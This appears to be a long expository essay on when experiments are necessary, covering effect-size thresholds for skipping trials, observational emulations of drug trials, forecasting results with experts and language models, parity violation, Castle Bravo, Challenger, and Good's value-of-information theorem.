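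Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, tried to say how large is large enough. They compare the effect of a treatment with how much the condition varies without it, much as an engineer compares a signal with background noise. One of their examples is a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The mother covers the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead comes out within ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, the child had gone through 720 periods of ten seconds without any movement. Glasziou and colleagues count this as half a success rather than none, to avoid dividing by zero, and get a rate ratio of

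$$\frac{1/1}{0.5/720}=1440$$

A port-wine stain is a birthmark that stays much the same for years. One that hasn't changed in ten years might fade within three months of laser treatment. The monthly rate of fading after treatment would then be (1/3)/(0.5/120), or 80, times the rate before it, using 0.5 instead of zero for the number of times the stain faded without treatment.

"When are randomised trials unnecessary? Picking signal from noise" proposes two conditions for accepting an effect without a randomised trial: the rate ratio should be above 10, and the probability of seeing such a difference by chance should be below 0.01. The threshold of 10 is based on simulations in which confounders generally needed implausibly strong associations to create ratios beyond 5 to 10, which fits Cornfield's arithmetic. The paper describes the threshold as a rule of thumb and calls for more research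 on it. Its examples of treatments that doctors adopted without randomised trials include insulin for diabetes, ether for anaesthesia and blood transfusion for severe bleeding.

A very large ratio from one child is still weak evidence about the next, because people tend to report successes and forget failures. Glasziou and colleagues therefore looked for a series of cases and found one in which the technique had worked for 15 of 19 children. This was enough for them to recommend the technique, but not to compare it with others that might work about as well. The same limit applied to sulphonamides, early antibacterial drugs. Their effect on some deadly infections was dramatic enough to see without a trial, but doctors needed controlled trials to find out whether the drugs helped with other conditions.

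Beta-carotene fails the test, since Glasziou and colleagues put its relative risk at around 2. Smoking is close to the tenfold threshold, but its effect takes decades to appear, so the case against it needed much more evidence than the relative risk alone. CAST shows that the threshold has to apply to the outcome that matters. The drugs had a fast and obvious effect on extra heartbeats, but nobody had seen a tenfold effect on deaths.

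Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel (2023), in *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine*, argue that if patients are almost certain to die soon without treatment, a control group adds nothing. One of the three works for a company that makes defibrillators, and the argument applies to that treatment. The argument is sound when the untreated outcome is certain, but few medical conditions are as predictable as a fall from an aircraft without a parachute.

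Parachutes save lives only under certain conditions. In a satirical trial, Yeh and colleagues (2018) persuaded 23 people to jump from an aircraft parked on the ground, with either a parachute or an empty backpack, and nobody in either group was hurt. Real trials can have a similar problem. People join them when they and their doctors think that either treatment would be acceptable, so the participants may be those for whom the treatment matters least.

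### How often do observational predictions match trials?

Most treatments have moderate effects, so it matters how often careful adjustment gets the right answer. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports on RCT-DUPLICATE, which tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using American insurance records. For each trial, the team looked for patients who would have qualified, matched those who started one drug with those who started another on more than 100 characteristics, and compared the two groups. The team publicly registered each plan before looking at the outcomes.

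The table gives five of the comparisons. Each number is the rate of bad outcomes on the drug divided by the rate in the comparison group, so a number below 1 means bad outcomes were less common on the drug.

| Trial | Condition | Records before adjustment | Records after adjustment | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | Diabetes | 0.65 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
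| HORIZON-PFT | Osteoporosis | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| CAROLINA | Diabetes | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

In LEADER, the drug prevented 13% of heart attacks, strokes and similar events, but the unadjusted records suggested 43%. Adjustment removed most of the error. In HORIZON-PFT, the drug looked slightly harmful before adjustment, presumably because doctors had given it to people with weaker bones. But in SAVOR-TIMI, the drug had no effect, and the records suggested a 19% benefit even after adjustment. In IMPACT, the adjusted records suggested harm while the trial found a benefit, and neither result was plausibly due to chance.

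Across all 32 trials, the correlation between the estimates from the records and those from the trials was 0.82, and the estimate from the records fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval 66% of the time. For the 16 trials whose design the team could copy closely, the correlation was 0.93 and 88% of the estimates fell inside the interval. For the other 16, the figures were 0.53 and 50%. The team made this division after seeing the results and had chosen trials that looked easy to copy, so a typical observational study would probably do worse.

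Researchers who already know a trial's result may also steer towards it without meaning to. RCT-DUPLICATE included two trials whose results were not yet public. For CAROLINA, the records predicted 0.91 and the trial later found 0.98. For PRONOUNCE, they predicted 1.35 and the trial found 1.28. Both predictions were close, but PRONOUNCE was so small that its confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, and almost any prediction would have fallen within it.

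*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 such comparisons from 49 studies, including RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between the observational and trial estimates was only 0.58, rising to 0.83 in the 62 cases where researchers had closely copied the trial's design. In 79% of cases, the difference between the two estimates was no larger than chance could explain. But small studies can pass this test even when their estimates differ considerably, because their margins of error are wide. Nearly all the comparisons concerned drugs, and the review excluded diet, behaviour and public policy.

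The latest Cochrane review of the question, *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs* (Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2024), seems more favourable. It combined 34 earlier reviews and found that estimates from randomised trials differed from observational ones by an average factor of 1.08 (1.01 to 1.15). In 23 of the 34, the two kinds of study agreed on average. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If observational studies doubled half of all effects and halved the rest, the average factor would be 1 even though every estimate was badly wrong. The results varied a great deal between reviews, which is one reason Toews and colleagues rated their confidence in the evidence as low.

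Advertising is a harder case, because a computer system shows each advertisement to people who are likely to respond. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, took 663 randomised experiments at Facebook and tried to reproduce their results using only the treatment groups, by comparing users who saw the advertisement with users who did not. They had over 5,000 pieces of information about each user, more than nearly any advertiser could obtain. In the experiments, the typical campaign raised purchases by 5%. Their best method of adjustment put the increase at 24%, and an older matching method put it at 64%. For outcomes such as viewing a page, the experiments found a typical increase of 29%, while the two methods gave 83% and 173%.

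Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook runs an auction each time it can show someone an advertisement, and it doesn't keep all the details that determine who wins. Researchers therefore can't observe the confounders, and more records of the same kind wouldn't reveal them. In the drug studies, researchers at least had diagnoses and prescriptions, which are much of the information a doctor uses to choose a drug.

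### Predicting experiments from other experiments

The same three researchers had far more success when they predicted a campaign's effect from past experiments on other campaigns. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023), they trained a model on 2,226 randomised experiments, each of which had measured one campaign's true effect. The model learned how that effect varied with features such as the budget and the number of people who clicked and then bought something. That number is a poor measure of what an advertisement causes, since many of those people would have bought the product anyway, but it can help predict the true effect once enough experiments have shown how the two are related.

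The model's predictions accounted for 88% of the variation in effects per dollar among campaigns outside its training data, compared with 19% for the industry's usual click-based measure. When trained on only 50 experiments, the model accounted for 37%. Its predictions were less accurate for campaigns less like those it was trained on. The figure was 72% for advertisers with no earlier experiments, and it fell by 25 percentage points when the researchers trained the model without any travel companies and then tested it on them. The method therefore depends on whether new campaigns come from the same population as the earlier ones.

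People who study human behaviour make similar forecasts informally whenever they decide which experiment to run. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts of research results posted on a public platform between 2020 and 2024. The average forecast was a good guide to which treatments would work better, but forecasters overestimated the size of the effects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other forecasters, expertise in the field didn't help, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022), behavioural scientists did no better than simple rules and often did worse, and they too overestimated how well interventions work.

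Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now make such forecasts from a written description of an experiment. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on one large study. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. Like them, it predicted well which effects would be larger, but it overestimated the size of the effects.

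A model's training data may include the results it is supposed to predict. Ashokkumar and colleagues checked for this by separately analyzing studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, and the correlation stayed high. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, also found that models predicted the direction of effects better than their size, but the foreign-policy experiments they used were published in 2022 and could have been in a recent model's training data.

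In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) got much worse results when they asked models to simulate individual participants in two trials of ways to promote COVID-19 vaccination, one in Ghana and one in Sweden. In the Swedish data they kept for testing, paying people raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models they had trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Training the models on a small pilot sample from the same trial brought their predictions closer, but their errors were not significantly smaller than those of a forecast that the treatments would have no effect.

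GPT-4o predicted an effect of 4.2 points for the Swedish payment, which was closer to the published figure for the whole trial than to the test data. This suggests that the model may have remembered the answer. But models don't always recall results they were trained on. OLMo 2 failed to reproduce the Swedish result even though the trial appears in its public training data. All the models that Batistoni and colleagues used are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their failure is better evidence of how hard the task is than of what current models can do.

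The strongest evidence on current models comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave six models without internet access the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of them randomised trials. The models' forecasts were then compared with results that became public only after each model's training data ended. Vivalt excluded studies whose findings had appeared earlier in talks or abstracts, and asked the models to report any results they remembered. They reported none for the remaining studies, but recognised some of the excluded ones.

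GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the test, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Half its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported result. Many of the true effects were small, so a forecaster who always said "no effect" would often have been close too. Average squared error is a fairer comparison, and it was 0.021 for Astra and 0.040 for a forecast of zero. Taking square roots, the typical error was about 0.15 standard deviations and the typical effect about 0.20. Part of that error is random variation in the trials. Where Vivalt could subtract it, the typical error was about 0.12. That is accurate enough to separate promising treatments from unpromising ones, but a treatment with a forecast gain of 0.1 could still do nothing or do harm.

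These forecasts still depend on experiments, because the models were trained on reports of many earlier ones. The studies Vivalt could use also had unusually detailed plans, and forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer. The models' uncertainty estimates gave some indication of how large their errors would be. When Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, the ranges from five of the six models contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors. Vivalt suggests that researchers concentrate their trials on questions where the forecasts are most uncertain and a clear answer could change a decision.

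## What happened when experts relied on a regularity where it had not been tested?

Sometimes a pattern has held for so long that experts extend it to new cases without noticing that they are making a forecast. Physicists did so with the mirror symmetry of natural laws until 1957, American weapons scientists did so in their calculations before a nuclear test in 1954, and NASA managers did so with the space shuttle's safety record until 1986. People remember these cases because the experts were wrong, and historians rarely write about untested assumptions that proved true, so the cases can't show how often such reliance fails.

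### Mirror symmetry and the weak interaction

Until 1957, physicists believed that the laws of nature are the same for left and right, a principle called the conservation of parity. They thought that if a process can happen, its mirror image can happen too, and just as often. Forman (1982), in *Parity*, imagines trying to explain to a being in a distant galaxy, using only messages, which way to turn at the order "Right face!" If the belief were true, no experiment the being could do would help.

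The principle of parity conservation had a good record. In 1924 Otto Laporte found a rule about which changes of energy level occur when an atom emits or absorbs light. According to Yang's *The law of parity conservation and other symmetry laws of physics* (1957), Eugene Wigner proved in 1927 that the rule follows from the mirror symmetry of the electromagnetic forces in the atom. Physicists then extended the idea to nuclear reactions and radioactive decay, and took its success as further support. In Norton's terms, a fact about electromagnetism had licensed the original inference, and physicists were now relying on that fact for other forces.

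One of these was the weak interaction, which causes a nucleus to emit an electron in beta decay. By 1956, physicists were puzzled by two particles, the theta and the tau, which seemed to have the same mass and lifetime but decayed differently. The theta decayed into two lighter particles called pions, and the tau into three. If weak decays conserved parity, or mirror symmetry, the theta and the tau had to be different particles. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang considered the alternative, that they were a single particle that decayed in both ways and the weak interaction did not conserve parity.

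In *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions* (1956), Lee and Yang looked for evidence against mirror symmetry and found none. Experiments had confirmed the symmetry very precisely for the electromagnetic force and the strong force, which holds nuclei together. But the weak interaction is so feeble that a violation there would have changed those results far too little to notice. They therefore called mirror symmetry in the weak interaction "only an extrapolated hypothesis".

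This was surprising because physicists had studied beta decay for decades. Lee and Yang explained it by splitting the interaction into a part that conserves parity, with strength C, and a part that does not, with strength C′. (Each part has five constants, but one is enough to show the problem.) The quantities that experimenters had measured, such as electron energies, depended only on |C|² + |C′|². This sum is 1 both when C = 1 and C′ = 0, which makes the interaction mirror-symmetric, and when C and C′ are both about 0.71, which breaks the symmetry as strongly as possible. The measurements therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two hypotheses, like the buckets from the near well, and repeating them would not have helped to tell the hypotheses apart.

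Lee and Yang proposed measuring something that a mirror reverses. Suppose that nuclei spinning anticlockwise, seen from above, emit most of their electrons downwards. A mirror standing beside them shows nuclei spinning clockwise that also emit most electrons downwards. But real nuclei that spin clockwise are the same nuclei turned upside down, so they emit most electrons upwards, and the mirror shows something that never happens. If θ is the angle between a nucleus's spin axis and the direction of its electron, the number of electrons per unit of solid angle is proportional to

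$$1+\alpha\cos\theta$$

Here α depends on products of C and C′, so it is zero if the interaction conserves parity.

### Wu's cobalt experiment

Chien-Shiung Wu, an expert on beta decay at Columbia University, carried out the test with four physicists at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington. They used radioactive cobalt-60. Its nuclei normally point in all directions, so the team had to line them up, which is possible only near absolute zero.

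*Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay* (Wu, Ambler and colleagues, 1957) describes how the team carried out the test. They grew a layer containing cobalt-60, about 0.05 mm thick, on the surface of a crystal so that the electrons could escape. A strong magnetic field warmed the crystal, and liquid helium carried the heat away. The team then isolated the crystal from the helium and removed the field, which cooled the crystal to about 0.003 degrees above absolute zero. Within about 20 seconds they raised a coil around the apparatus, and its vertical magnetic field lined up most of the cobalt nuclei.

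A small detector two centimetres above the cobalt flashed whenever an electron hit it, and a plastic rod more than a metre long carried the light to a counter. Two other detectors measured gamma rays to show how well the nuclei were aligned. After each run the team reversed the coil's field to flip the nuclei, so they could use a single detector to compare emission along the spin with emission against it.

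The detector counted more electrons when the spins pointed away from it. This difference disappeared along with the alignment as the crystal warmed over about six minutes. Wu and colleagues estimated α at about −0.4, which means roughly 60% of the electrons left on the side opposite the spin. With mirror symmetry, it would have been 50%.

The preparation took six months. According to NIST's *Reversal of the Parity Conservation Law in Nuclear Physics*, a history by team member Ralph Hudson, the team had to rebuild the apparatus in glass about halfway through. A second test took much less time. In January 1957, Leon Lederman heard about Wu's early results over a Friday lunch at Columbia. With Richard Garwin and Marcel Weinrich, he rearranged equipment at the university's particle accelerator to see which way electrons go when particles called muons decay. Lederman told the Academy of Achievement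 that they started collecting data on Monday evening and had the answer by 3 a.m. on Tuesday. Lederman (2006), in *Cracks in the Mirror*, calls it a 36-hour experiment. Physicists had already used the same arrangement of counters to measure muon lifetimes in many materials, but they had not checked whether the electrons had a preferred direction.

### The bets and the overlooked evidence

Many leading physicists had expected the symmetry to hold. *The Violation of Parity Conservation* (Franklin, 2005) recounts that Wolfgang Pauli was ready to bet a very large sum on it, and Felix Bloch offered to bet his hat. Richard Feynman bet Norman Ramsey $50 to $1, which are fair odds if a violation has about a 2% chance. But Feynman took the possibility seriously. The American Physical Society's *October 1956* reports that he had raised it at a conference in April 1956 on behalf of a colleague. A 2%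 chance of a violation was a reason to bet against it but a poor reason to skip the test, because so much of particle physics relied on the principle.

Other physicists' confidence discouraged testing. Okun (2001) recounts in *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow* that Iosif Shapiro wrote a report in the summer of 1956 proposing an experiment like Wu's, but that the eminent theorist Lev Landau, who was convinced that parity must be conserved, did not encourage him to publish it.

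Some evidence of the violation was already almost thirty years old. In 1928 Richard Cox and colleagues in New York bounced electrons from radium off two gold targets in turn and counted different numbers on the left and the right. Cox's student Carl Chase improved the detector and found the same asymmetry in nearly every reading. *Neutrino, parity violaton, V-A* (2018) suggests that Lee and Yang missed these papers because Cox and Chase could not have described their results in the right terms. Cox and Chase's stated purpose was to do with electrons what others had done with polarised light. They also seem to have mixed up left and right when writing up the results, since the published asymmetry has the wrong sign.

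Franklin adds that physicists in the 1930s were busy testing a different prediction, about forward and backward scattering. Many people also dismissed the anomaly because it vanished when experimenters used electrons from a hot wire. That is what should happen if the weak interaction causes the anomaly, because those electrons do not come from beta decay. But nobody was considering that hypothesis or recognised the result as evidence for it.

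Physicists had also extended other conservation laws to the weak interaction, and several of these held. Lee and Yang found that energy, momentum and electric charge appeared to be conserved there. They lacked similar evidence for angular momentum, but by the end of 1957 Yang reported good evidence that the symmetry behind it also held. A physicist who trusted all of these laws would have been right more often than the parity case suggests.

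### The symmetry that replaced it

Landau proposed a replacement in December 1956. He suggested that nature might treat left and right alike if every particle is also swapped with its antiparticle. Physicists call this symmetry CP, and Okun writes that the idea was widely accepted. It implied that a particle called the long-lived neutral K meson never decays into two pions.

Unlike parity in beta decay, CP had passed a relevant test, but a coarse one. A group at Dubna, near Moscow, found no two-pion decays among 600, and the laboratory's administrators then ended the search. To see how much this result could show, suppose that an event has probability p on each independent trial. The chance of not seeing it in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit, which for large n is close to

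$$\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For the Dubna group it gives 3/600, so their result was compatible with a violation in up to 0.5% of decays.

In June 1963 James Cronin, Val Fitch and two colleagues ran a more sensitive search at Brookhaven, near New York, for about 100 hours, using a detector Cronin had already built. They also wanted to check another group's odd result. Cronin (2008) recalls in *The Experimental Discovery of CP Violation* that their two-page proposal promised only a better upper limit, because they did not expect any two-pion decays. They found 45 among 22,700 decays, or about 1 in 500. At that rate, a search of 600 decays finds none about 30% of the time. Okun calls the Dubna group unlucky, but such bad luck is common, and the administrators had treated a weak result as a reason to stop.

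### Can one experiment settle a question?

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, had argued half a century earlier that an experiment in physics can never test a single hypothesis in isolation. Physicists need other assumptions to derive a prediction and to interpret their instruments. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but the experiment does not show which. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem argued that physicists could have kept the idea that light consists of particles and changed Newton's assumptions about how matter acts on them.

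Duhem also denied that there can be a *crucial experiment*, meaning one that proves a hypothesis by refuting its only rival. Such a proof would require a complete list of the possible hypotheses, which physicists can never be sure they have.

Franklin thinks the test of parity conservation is perhaps the clearest crucial experiment in the history of physics. The list of hypotheses was complete, because every theory either conserves parity or does not. That answers Duhem's second point, but the first still applies, since Wu's result depended on assumptions about the apparatus. The team tested several of them. To check whether the magnetic field was bending the electrons' paths and producing a false asymmetry, they attached cobalt to the same housing in a way that kept it too warm for its nuclei to align, and the asymmetry disappeared. The muon experiment then found a violation with different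 equipment and a different decay, so no fault peculiar to the cobalt apparatus could explain both results.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Discovery of CP Violation* compares the two cases. Wu's result contradicted mirror symmetry almost directly, and physicists accepted it at once. The argument from two-pion decays to CP violation depended on at least six further assumptions, for example that no third particle had gone undetected. Physicists proposed at least ten ways to preserve CP symmetry by dropping an assumption. One was to posit a "shadow" universe that affects ours only through the weak interaction. By the end of 1967, experimenters had tested and rejected all the proposals.

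This is a practical reply to Duhem and doesn't refute his logical point. Lee and Yang had described a way to keep mirror symmetry even if an experiment found an asymmetry. There might be two kinds of proton, each the mirror image of the other, with one kind far more common in our part of the universe. But on that hypothesis the cobalt in Wu's laboratory would still emit its electrons unevenly, so predicting what will happen when the nuclei line up doesn't require choosing between these explanations.

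### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a new kind of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014), the bomb's designers had predicted a yield of five or six megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT), but it produced fifteen.

About five hours later, radioactive powder began to fall on Rongelap Atoll. Many people there thought it was snow, and played in it and ate it. American authorities evacuated them too slowly. According to Brookings, 665 Marshall Islanders were overexposed to radiation. Islanders suffered health problems for years, including birth defects. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, about 80 miles away. One of its 23 crew members died of radiation sickness, and many others became seriously ill.

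The usual explanation is that the designers wrongly assumed that one ingredient, lithium-7, would add little to the explosion. Brookings and several well-known histories give versions of it. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, checked this explanation at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had made the prediction. The explanation is partly true, because nobody had studied the relevant reaction in detail before the test. One of the first published measurements appeared on the day of the explosion, and by July the laboratory's estimate of how readily the reaction happens had risen more than sixfold. That July estimate relied mostly on measurements that already existed, so a better estimate before the test would have taken little extra work.

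But when Bates and Chadwick recalculated the explosion with modern computer programs, they found that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. Scientists at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with theirs. Bates and Chadwick suspect another fault in the original calculations, perhaps in how they described materials under extreme conditions, and say that the real reason may never be fully understood. People had repeated the lithium-7 explanation for decades because an unmeasured quantity seemed to account so well for a surprising result, but the designers could have measured lithium-7 perfectly and still been wrong about the yield.

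The broader assumption was that the calculations would be roughly right for a device unlike any the country had tested. Only the Bravo test itself could check this for the whole device. People on the nearby atolls were exposed to fallout because the safety plans left too little room for error. Physicists had at least looked for a wide margin of safety in a 1946 report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. For Bravo, a margin would have meant moving the islanders away beforehand and keeping ships out of a much larger area. These precautions would also have protected people against an unexpected wind, which can carry fallout towards them even when the yield is as predicted.

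### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle returned safely from its first 24 flights. On 28 January 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its two booster rockets had let hot gas escape.

Engineers had found heat damage to the space shuttle's O-rings after several flights before the Challenger accident. The rings were not meant to burn, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, criticised this reasoning in its 1986 report. An appendix by commission member Richard Feynman, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, describes a flight on which gas eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because rings in tests had failed only when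 cut to a depth of one full radius. Feynman replied that if a bridge is supposed to carry a load without damage and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing.

The launch was also much colder than any before it. The joint that failed was at about −2°C, while the coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at about 12°C. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching. Managers answered that a ring had also been damaged on a warm day, and the company withdrew its advice. The discussion focused on flights with damage, and among those, temperature seemed to make little difference. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on three of the 20 launches at 19°C or above and on all four at 17°C or below.

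If temperature had no effect and the seven damaged flights fell at random among the 24, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat exaggerates what the engineers could have known, because the commission already suspected the cold when it sorted the flights. The engineers also had another plausible cause to consider, because damage had become more common after they raised the air pressure used to check the joints for leaks.

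Even so, checking the effect of cold would have taken very little effort. In 1985 Thiokol had squeezed an O-ring in a laboratory and released it to see whether it would spring back. At 38°C it stayed in contact with the metal. At 10°C it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. Feynman showed the same loss of springiness at a public hearing with a clamp and a glass of iced water. NASA could also have waited for a warmer day to launch.

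Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The safe flights were weak evidence for the lower figure. If each flight has the same chance p of disaster, the 95% upper limit after 24 safe flights comes from

$$(1-p)^{24}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/24}\approx 0.117$$

NASA's flight record therefore could not rule out a risk of nearly 12% per flight. By the rule of three, NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights to rule out a risk above 1 in 100,000.

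An upper limit is not a best guess. For that, the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the *rule of succession*. Someone who starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then sees k failures in n trials, should give the next trial a probability of failure of

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

With no failures in 24 flights, the estimated chance that the next flight fails is 1/26, or nearly 4%. The calculation is the same as for the marbles with a = 1, where the chance that the next marble matches 24 earlier ones is 25/26.

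Laplace's starting assumption is too pessimistic for a carefully built spacecraft, since it gives the first flight a 50% chance of disaster. But a better prior needs evidence from outside the flight record, because safe flights barely distinguish the engineers' estimate of the risk, 1 in 100, from the managers' estimate, 1 in 100,000. A run of 24 safe flights has a probability of 79% under the engineers' estimate and 99.98% under the managers', a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 in the managers' favour. A disaster on the next flight is 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'.

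Feynman pointed to other evidence that was already available. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. He thought special care might reduce the rate to below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. All these figures are rates for launches in general, so none of them accounts for the cold that morning.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam broke off during launch and damaged a wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem because those shuttles had landed safely. When the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

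## When does an agent lose nothing by not experimenting?

Squeezing an O-ring in a laboratory cost very little, and the result was a good reason to delay a launch. Another test might cost as little and still be useless, because nobody would act differently whatever the result. The *value of information* measures this difference. It is the expected utility of choosing after seeing a test's result, minus the expected utility of choosing without it. (*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent. An action's *expected utility* is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.)

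Suppose the family's near well runs dry. They can drink from the far well, which they think is sound with probability 90%, or fetch water from a river. River water has a utility of 0, sound well water 10 and fouled water −100. Without a test, drinking from the far well has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so they go to the river. But they also have the paper strip, which turns red for fouled water and is right 95% of the time for either kind of water. If they drink from the far well only when the strip doesn't turn red, they get sound water with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and fouled water with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. This plan has an expected utility of 0.855 × 10 − 0.005 × 100 = 8.05, so the test is worth doing if the walk and the use of the strip reduce their utility by less than 8.05.

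If fouled water were merely unpleasant, with a utility of −4, the family would drink from the far well without testing it. They would also drink after a red strip, because the water would still have about a 32% chance of being sound, and 0.32 × 10 is more than 0.68 × 4. The strip would therefore be worth nothing to them, even though it could change their beliefs a great deal.

### Good's theorem

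In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent who will use it properly. He was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less evidence is equally correct relative to its own evidence. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had already published a closely related argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had left a proof of a similar result in an unpublished note (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

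The proof takes a few lines. Let P(Hᵢ) be the agent's probability for hypothesis i, and let uᵢⱼ be the utility of action j if that hypothesis is true. A free test has possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. Define

$$S_{jk}=\sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

This is the part of action j's expected utility that comes from cases where the test gives result k. An agent who skips the test must choose one action for all these cases, so the best it can get is the largest total, over k, for any single action. An agent who looks can choose the best action for each result separately. Therefore

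$$\sum_k \max_j S_{jk}\;\ge\;\max_j \sum_k S_{jk}$$

Seeing a test's result before acting can't lower an agent's expected payoff, because the agent can still choose the same action after every result. The agent loses nothing by skipping the test exactly when a single action is best, or tied for best, whatever the result.

The theorem is about averages, so true evidence can still make things worse on a particular day. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 in any weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out is worth 7 on average, so this person would stay in. If they learned that it wasn't raining, they would go out, because the average would now be 10. If it was windy, they would then get 6 instead of 8. Finding out whether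 it's raining is still a good idea beforehand, because it gives a two-thirds chance of an option worth 10 on average and a one-third chance of 8. That is about 9.3 overall, compared with 8 for staying in without finding out.

### Agents who should refuse free evidence

Good's proof assumes that the test does not affect the thing the agent is uncertain about, and that each state of the world leads to exactly one of several non-overlapping pieces of evidence. Pettigrew gives an example that breaks the second assumption. A man has a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If it is rose or teal, he will tell you "rose or teal", and if it is ochre, he will tell you "teal or ochre". You can take a bet that gains 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Before he speaks, the bet has an expected utility of −1/3, so you should refuse it. But if you respond to his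 answer only by ruling out the colour he left out, you will give teal a probability of 1/2 whichever answer he gives, and you will take the bet. You would avoid the mistake if you knew how he chose his answers, because you would then know that he says "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre.

The agent must also expect to update by Bayes' rule. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that an agent who is unsure of this can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant evidence. For example, people who expect to panic at any worrying test result may do better not to take the test. Information can also hurt if other people react to it, as when an insurer raises the premium of someone who has had a genetic test.

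Other exceptions involve agents who do not maximise expected utility. In 2008 Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld discussed agents who may refuse free evidence because they hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Pettigrew illustrates how this can happen with an urn, first used by Daniel Ellsberg, that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Suppose a cautious agent judges each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning. A bet on "yellow or black" has a 2/3 chance, while a bet on "yellow or red" might have a chance of only 1/3, so the agent prefers the first.

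Now suppose someone offers to tell the agent whether the ball is yellow before it chooses. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, the first bet wins only on black, which might be impossible, while the second wins on red, which has at least a 1/3 chance, so the agent would choose the second. Listening leads to the same result as betting on "yellow or red" from the start, which the agent thinks is worse than the first bet, so it prefers not to listen. *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) favours decision rules that permit such agents to avoid free evidence over rules that require them to avoid it.

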